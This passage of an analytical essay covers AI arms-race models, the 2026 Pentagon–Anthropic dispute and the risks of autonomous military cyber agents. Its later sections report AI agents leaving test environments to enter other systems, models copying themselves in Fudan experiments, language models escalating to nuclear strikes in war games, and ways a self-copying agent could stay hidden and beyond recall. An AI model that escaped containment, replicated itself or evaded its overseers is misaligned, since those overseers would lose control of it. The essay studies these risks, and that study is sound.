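Richardson fitted his equations to the military budgets of the main continental powers between 1909 and 1913. The fit was very good, but it had only four data points. He acknowledged the model's main weakness, which is that it describes "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Its states never negotiate, look ahead or run out of money. It treats a dollar spent on patching hospital computers as no less frightening to the rival than a dollar spent on attack tools. It also has no technical progress,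 so it leaves out the possibility that both states get better weapons because companies are building better coding assistants.

The model also assumes that each state knows what the other has, which is a poor assumption in cyberspace. Suppose each state believes its rival's arsenal is m times its real size. Each then reacts with strength mk instead of k. In the stable case above, an overestimate of 2.4 times raises 0.5 to 1.2, and a rivalry that would have settled at 20 grows without limit. The threshold in that case is an overestimate of two times. American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 were too high by a much larger factor.

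Nobody has credible values of k and a for cyber conflict or military AI, but there is recent evidence of both fear and restraint. Congress has so far refused to fund the Pentagon's $46.0 billion of AI infrastructure, which looks like restraint (a large a), although the cost of AI was not the main reason. American export controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips, which looks like fear (a large l). This is probably the clearest case of action and reaction in AI so far, though it began with trade restrictions rather than a cyberattack.

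### Trading safety for speed

States or companies that race to build one very powerful AI system are also tempted to skip safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

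A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Now let one of them reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse ÷ µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε ÷ 2. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

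s = µ ÷ 2e

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams the formula becomes µ ÷ en, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
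|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, as does a technology that rewards skill over recklessness. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, with enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of skill at µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and five teams will probably include a strong one.

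In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capability or their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and if two teams are almost equally capable, they take almost no precautions.

How far these results apply to states depends partly on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the Armstrong model gives every team a payoff of zero, so it hurts them all equally. The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019) instead places the risk on the careless player alone, so a careful player can win because a careless one ruins itself. Military cyber tools could fit either description. An agent might wreck only its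 owner's network, but NotPetya spread around the world and reached a Russian oil company.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how rivalry affects the pace of AI development. In its model, three AI laboratories choose how much of their computing to devote to making models more capable. Each wants to move quickly because the leader is more likely to win a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that beats top human experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

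The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan tuned the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the assumed speed, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The gap between private and shared incentives is more informative. Under a shared rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Laboratories also offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the laboratories speed up and it falls only to 66%.

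Gan partly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how the number of laboratories affects risk. Gan calculates that going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk to 53%, while going from three to four raises it to 81%. But if each new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, each may go more slowly as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

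Gan's results on openness are compatible with the Armstrong result, although they look like its opposite. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry, but if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Rival militaries are very unlikely to share that much. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace, so secrecy is dangerous when rivals are already holding back.

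There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, along with a taste for risk. Defence ministers may choose differently from participants in a laboratory game, although most of them also dislike falling behind.

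### Is it an arms race?

All of these models assume that somebody is racing. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, disputed the usual term, "arms race", in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars generally reserve it for rivals that increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued that military AI didn't qualify because it took less than 1% of the American defence budget, and because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still worried that competition could push armed forces to field systems they hadn't tested properly, or to let machines speed up combat until people lost control of it.

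His spending test now gives a slightly different result. AI infrastructure made up about 3% of the Pentagon's total request for 2027, and growth on that scale might well have counted as an arms race if Congress had funded it.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the danger of talking about an AI race from the dangers of competing in one and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can do harm, because it makes caution look like losing and gives the rival a reason to expect the worst.

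Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and find it far from clear that the US and China are racing. They note that neither has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, that China doesn't publicly talk or act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

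This evidence is suggestive, but some of it is weak. The chip sales may show only that Nvidia lobbies well, and a secret Chinese programme wouldn't appear in public speeches. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues also concede that if the story of a race takes hold, China may feel forced to race, which would make the story true.

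The term "arms race" seems to fit the contest over access to networks better than the contest over AI models. The United States and China break into each other's systems and react to what they find, and civilian customers don't want access to foreign power grids. AI companies are also racing, but mostly against each other for customers.

### The Manhattan trap

The sceptics may be wrong, and two governments may race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They reason from the same premises as people who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their survival.

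One consequence is a risk of war. If an American project could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China didn't understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race. If China didn't understand, the United States would have no need to race. Secrecy would be hard to maintain because the project would need enormous data centres. If China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

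Even without a war, the government would have to control a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces. Rivals would keep up with slow progress, so only very fast progress could produce such a lead, and that would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. If the government did control it, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country and could end the democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect.

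From these dangers Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their example uses these payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the table in the paper has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. That looks like a slip, because holding back would then always be best and there would be no dilemma.)

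Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p exceeds about 11%, so very little trust is enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If mutual restraint were still worth 10 but racing alone were worth more, racing would always be the better choice. The states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

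The argument is therefore strongest against people who believe in a decisive advantage. James Fearon, in another of the RAND essays, doubts that even AGI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, since the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, there is much less to win and less reason to attack a rival's project. Leaders also have to believe in the danger before it can restrain them, and many may consider superintelligence science fiction.

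Ordinary cyber conflict is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A state that spies while its rival abstains gets the rival's secrets while giving up little, and does better than it would under mutual restraint. There is therefore little reason to expect the United States and China to stop hacking each other just because they both understand the situation.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps accepts much of the security dilemma but concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly. If uncertainty is what makes rivals dangerous, the worst time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is. Once AGI exists, governments could also use it to simulate crises, which might show a president how Beijing would read a naval blockade or what sanctions would do to the world economy. If rivals used similar simulations, they might misread each other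 less.

She proposes combining speed with "structured transparency", in which governments and companies would publish test results and the scale of their training without revealing the models themselves. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and admits that a state may lose out if it opens up and its rival doesn't.

The history that Kreps uses counts partly against her, because it supports transparency well and speed rather poorly. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty, but all of them happened after the atomic bomb had arrived. Better information, much of it from reconnaissance satellites, ended the belief in a missile gap.

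Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues against speed in the same collection. He notes that the three leading AI companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do, and that companies that once tested a model for months before release now give outside testers only days or weeks. In 2025 he expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there is far less time to build shared simulations than Kreps assumes.

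Fast progress can also increase the uncertainty that Kreps wants to reduce. A foreign intelligence service that judged GPT-6 Astra by a careful assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, would have been badly wrong. Transparency could help, but only if the tests kept up with the models.

### "What about China?"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump, answering the next day, allowed for some guardrails but wanted to keep America's lead over China, because "whoever wins with AI wins".

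The argument for racing China rests on three assumptions: China is close enough to take the lead, it would keep going if the United States slowed down, and American speed keeps it behind. The third assumption is doubtful because Chinese companies learn from published American research and, allegedly, from distilling American models. If so, slower American progress would also slow China somewhat. China's chip shortage also weakens the first assumption, although its best open models are only months behind in cyber tests.

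Uncertainty about China tends to favour racing even when the evidence for it is thin. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that a superintelligence it builds would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back. The decision depends on which estimate it uses, but experts disagree about whether Beijing even wants AGI, so they can't reliably choose between the two.

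The example also assumes that an American project would remove the Chinese danger. Let w be the chance that China gets there anyway. If the two risks are independent, the total risk from racing is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − w)

This is below 20% only if w is below about 11%. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts China's chance nearly in half, but an American crash programme might raise that chance by frightening Beijing into starting its own.

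Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a government AI project, answered the safety objection in 2024 by arguing that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China wouldn't attack first, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. A government that can't measure its lead will also be afraid to give any of it up. Trump said that America was ahead and treated this as a reason to keep going. Had it been behind, he would presumably have said that it had to catch up, so his case for speed doesn't depend much on what China is doing.

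Chinese officials can hear all this. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman cite as a reason for China to fear for its security. But two weeks after his remarks, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is normal for rivals to talk while they compete, and the talks don't show that either side has slowed down.

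Rivalry used in this way can speed up AI without any military purchase. The Pentagon's full request for AI infrastructure would have brought private spending levels forward by about 39 days. If fear of China prevented a slowdown of even six months, its effect was more than four times as large. Nobody can say how much that fear contributed, because AI companies and their investors also have commercial reasons not to slow down. Trump's argument was also about winning in general, and a president could make it just as easily without any Chinese hacking of American networks.

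## What military demand does to safety limits, testing and secrecy

Fear of losing a race also affects the terms on which a government buys AI. A government in a hurry may reject limits that the developer considers necessary, or deploy a model before anyone has tested it properly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented case, because two lawsuits made much of the private correspondence public.

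### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Although Anthropic was known for its caution, it had already agreed to let the military use its model to attack foreign networks, so that use was never in dispute.

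In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its portal for staff, and asked Anthropic to make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Senior officials later said the company had begun with 25 pages of restrictions, according to a *New York Times* report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

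In his emails, Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an engineering judgement that may not hold for a better model. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would not be enough, and this objection gets stronger as models improve.

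The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If that was true, limits on those uses would have restricted the military little, and the disagreement was mostly about who decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had come to think the officials who signed the original contracts were careless. He also said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

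No commander could accept that during a missile attack. But Anthropic's limits were only written terms. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery.

### The sanction and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

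Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote "we are very close here". He then publicly denied that any negotiation was active, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

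The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Judges refuse to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules that the measures were illegal |
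| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Judges uphold the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with it after delivery. Their remaining argument was that officials didn't trust the company.

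The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its September majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

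At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Both descriptions fit every model that the Pentagon has bought to replace Claude. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If unpredictability is a reason to reject a model from a distrusted supplier, it is also a reason to be careful about what a trusted supplier's model is allowed to do unsupervised.

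The government's best argument is about planning, since a general does need to know in advance what a tool may be used for. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But the usual remedy is to buy another tool, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

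### A purge with moving deadlines

Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Claude was 27 August, but later memos moved it to 2 September and then to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems and remove it by 1 September. This is probably the letter that the *Times* says many of the largest contractors received in mid-July. The order was hard to carry out, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know which products contain Claude. Within about a month the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they didn't have to remove anything for now.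 A Pentagon official called this guidance temporary and said the ban was still absolute.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, got permission to use versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on an "experimental" basis despite the ban. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks after the ban. Officials told the *Times* that the agency was using it to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

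A stronger but second-hand claim is that the NSA was using Mythos in actual offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Officials' word "experimental" could describe many kinds of use. Parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, in June because the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

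Michael said in September that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that users of Maven, the military's intelligence system, preferred ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He had a clear interest in saying so, but he also admitted that it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it.

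### Who had the leverage?

Anthropic could not control the models it had already delivered, so its leverage came from being able to withhold the next one. That leverage matters because a model can fall behind within months, but only if no competitor sells something as good. The Pentagon could replace the ordinary versions of Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had similar products. Officials thought they had no substitute for Mythos, so the NSA kept using it despite a ban by its own department.

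A company's leverage over a government therefore lasts about as long as its technical lead, which can be short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, soon matched Mythos Preview on one British cyber test. A firm whose model has no rival comes close to having the "effective veto power" over military AI that a commentary in Fortune (2026) criticizes, but most other firms do not have that power.

The government could pressure Anthropic by cancelling its contracts, and Hegseth's first announcement would also have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, military contractors that supply much of its computing power. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It kept improving its models anyway, but a smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

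Other companies accepted the Pentagon's main condition. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's action (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). This table compares the terms as the companies and news reports described them in early 2026.

| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
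|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon refused) | Most military uses, including offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | No published limit beyond the law | No published limit beyond the law |

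A few days after signing, OpenAI added the surveillance wording following public criticism. Its limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, although OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. However, OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic had stricter wording but almost no way to check whether the military followed it. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement in an internal memo as "safety theater", but a loose rule may restrain a user more than a strict one if only the loose rule can be checked.

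Military demand removed some contractual limits from most of the market within a few months. There were fewer limits left to remove on cyber operations, because Anthropic had conceded those before the dispute began.

### Why a state might build an autonomous cyber agent

None of these contract terms deals with the danger that states will build fully autonomous cyber agents, field them too early and then be unable to recall them. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University predict this in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. It wouldn't require superintelligence. They thought that AI tools in 2025 could already do, or nearly do, every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use its access to achieve its goal. They thought the main missing part was a reliable "operations module"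 to plan a campaign and direct the other tools. Since then, OpenAI's Astra models have planned and carried out a whole intrusion in a British test, so much of that part now seems to exist.

Dubber and Lazar think that states want such agents for coercion, because a threat to a rival's electricity, fuel and water is frightening. The evidence for this is only limited, since cyber operations have very rarely won concessions. Volt Typhoon showed that states do want access to infrastructure, but human operators kept that access for five years without an autonomous agent.

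They also suggest that an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. This might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. But a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and a state that reveals its access to a power grid will probably lose that access. Nuclear powers have also said that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, so they might well want a human to decide whether to black out a rival's cities.

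The dead hand explains why a state would want an AI agent rather than ordinary malware. Defenders patch flaws and replace machines, so somebody or something has to keep renewing the state's access, even when nobody is left to give orders.

A cyber agent has to work without an operator if the network it is in has no outside connection, or if it must stay silent to avoid detection. A jammed drone over Ukraine faces the same problem. This need for autonomy, together with the shortage of skilled operators, seems more likely than nuclear-style deterrence to lead to military AI cyber agents, because each step towards autonomy would look like a small practical improvement.

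### Would states field them too early?

Dubber and Lazar argue that if states believe their rivals are building such agents, they will field their own as soon as they can, "even when they are not fully tested". The same trade of safety for speed appears in formal models of AI races. Dubber and Lazar infer this haste from states' motives, so the claim needs evidence about how armed forces behave.

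American policy on ordinary AI models favours speed. An official told the *Times* that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release, far faster than Hegseth's 30-day limit requires. In 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. Four days may be enough for a tool that drafts memos, but it is far too short to learn how an agent behaves over weeks inside an unfamiliar network.

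The cyber units themselves seem more careful, judging by how gradually Army Cyber Command trains its agents. An intelligence service also has reason to test, because a clumsy agent can expose access that took years to get. Dubber and Lazar's claim is therefore weakest for peacetime spying, where patience is useful. It is stronger for a government that expects to lose its access anyway, because war has begun or its networks are about to go offline. Such a government risks little by releasing an agent it hasn't finished testing.

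### Calling back software that copies itself

A tank that escapes its owner's control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare the result to an industrial accident. Software can copy itself onto other people's machines. It might do so because its designers wanted it to survive attacks, or because its planning system calculated that copies would help finish the job.

Defenders have to find every copy, because a single remaining one could start again. If they have a 99% chance of finding each copy and each search is independent, their chance of finding all of them is 37% for a hundred copies and about 0.004% for a thousand.

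Searches for copies aren't really independent, because whatever reveals one copy may reveal the others. That helps defenders a great deal on servers they can search, but nobody can search every neglected server.

The bigger problem for the argument is that AI agents do need something like fuel, in the form of computing hardware. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could run on an ordinary office computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least thirteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Machines with that much memory are expensive, and their owners tend to notice unauthorized use.

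Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could put full copies only on idle clusters and leave tiny loaders elsewhere. It could also split the model across many machines, but this would slow it down. If each word, roughly speaking, has to pass through twenty machines with a delay of a twentieth of a second at each, the agent produces one word a second. A task that needs a million words of reasoning and commands would take almost twelve days, compared with under three hours at a hundred words a second. Dubber and Lazar accept that such delays are real but expect states to solve them as engineering problems within a few years.

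Some AI agents may become impossible to recall, because models are getting smaller for a given level of skill. If an agent good enough to break into badly maintained networks fits on a gaming computer, millions of machines could host it. This is most likely to happen with small agents, since the strongest models would be easier to cut off from the computing power they need.

In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves. One model started a separate working copy in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Copying onto a machine that the model already controls is much easier than surviving on someone else's. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute broke self-replication into smaller tasks and judged that the models of that time could do many of them but weren't yet a credible threat. Models have since become far better at hacking,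 so the judgment that they weren't a credible threat can't be relied on for 2026.

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. The best-known cases since then are not fully autonomous either. The Chinese group that used Claude kept people in charge of the important steps, and the US Army's agents defend its own networks within fixed limits.

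The evidence that developers can lose control of an agent has become much stronger. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems. The agents came from companies and weren't military weapons. They mostly got in by basic means, which is worrying because containment failed without a sophisticated new attack. To become the danger that Dubber and Lazar describe, an agent would also have to keep itself running where its owner couldn't reach it. Still, a military laboratory that builds agents to break into networks faces a harder containment problem than a company.

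### Language models in war games

Armed forces may also use AI to advise commanders, which could make a cyber crisis worse even if no agent escapes. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had language models control eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day the models chose actions ranging from talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

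All five models tested tended to escalate, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate over the fourteen days. Some built up arms even in the peaceful scenario. The most violent and erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks were rare overall.

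*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, included the human players that the earlier experiment lacked. In it, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China. Language models simulated the same teams and broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. An officer who used such a model to predict a particular rival leader's decisions would therefore learn very little about that leader.

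Later work is more mixed. Researchers at CSIS put 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven models in 2025 and found that some, including a Chinese Qwen model, recommended escalation much more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused Rivera and Mukobi's design and substantially reduced escalation with two simple changes that needed no retraining. But in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave way completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

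These experiments do not show that a model would start a war. The models may have treated the games as fiction, and players are more likely to use nuclear strikes when these are on the list of actions. The experiments do show that behaviour depends heavily on the model, the instructions and even time pressure. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about its successor, or about a military edition whose makers have removed some of its refusals. Testing would have to start again with each release, which is difficult for a force that wants every release within a month.

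### The case for military testing

Armed forces have strong reasons to want predictable AI, since a weapon that behaves unexpectedly can kill its users. They also have more experience than any AI company in testing dangerous machines. American nuclear weapons have been in crashes and fires, but none has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, largely because engineers designed them to prevent one. Even Stuxnet, which spread far beyond Natanz, was written to damage only a particular arrangement of machines and to stop spreading on a set date.

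Military research has sometimes made software safer for everyone. In a DARPA programme that began in 2012, engineers wrote mathematically verified software for an unmanned helicopter. DARPA then gave professional hackers access to one part of the aircraft's computer, and they couldn't break out of it to disrupt the flight. Few commercial customers would have paid for that much assurance. But the method requires an exact description of what the software should do, which nobody can write for a language model.

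The Pentagon also tests the models it buys. The court record in Anthropic's case shows that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluated each new version of Claude before deploying it, and that Anthropic neither carried out nor supervised those tests. An independent customer that can reject a product is a useful check, and many companies that buy AI do less testing.

Long experience with a weapon doesn't guarantee that it will be used safely. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which the Army had used since the 1980s, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. The operators had trusted the system's identification of targets. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing and senior approval. It is the rule that would best address Dubber and Lazar's concerns, but it explicitly doesn't apply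 to autonomous cyber capabilities, the kind of system they fear.

Governments may also guard models better than companies can. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies couldn't yet protect their models against the most capable state hackers and would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Classified networks, cleared staff and guarded buildings would make theft harder. But a hacking tool stolen from the NSA helped NotPetya spread, and in 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's own inquiry called security in the unit that made them "woefully lax". Both agencies are good at keeping secrets by most standards, and an AI agent would be as easy to copy as those tools were.

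Military use probably improves reliability where failures are visible and the work is routine. It helps less with new systems that armed forces use rarely and in secret.

### What secrecy does to testing

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a magnetic torpedo detonator so secret that most submarine crews had never trained with it. The Navy had fired it at a real target only twice. Secrecy protected the design from the enemy, but it also kept out people who might have discovered that it didn't work. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The office responsible blamed the crews, and it took until late 1943 to fix all the faults.

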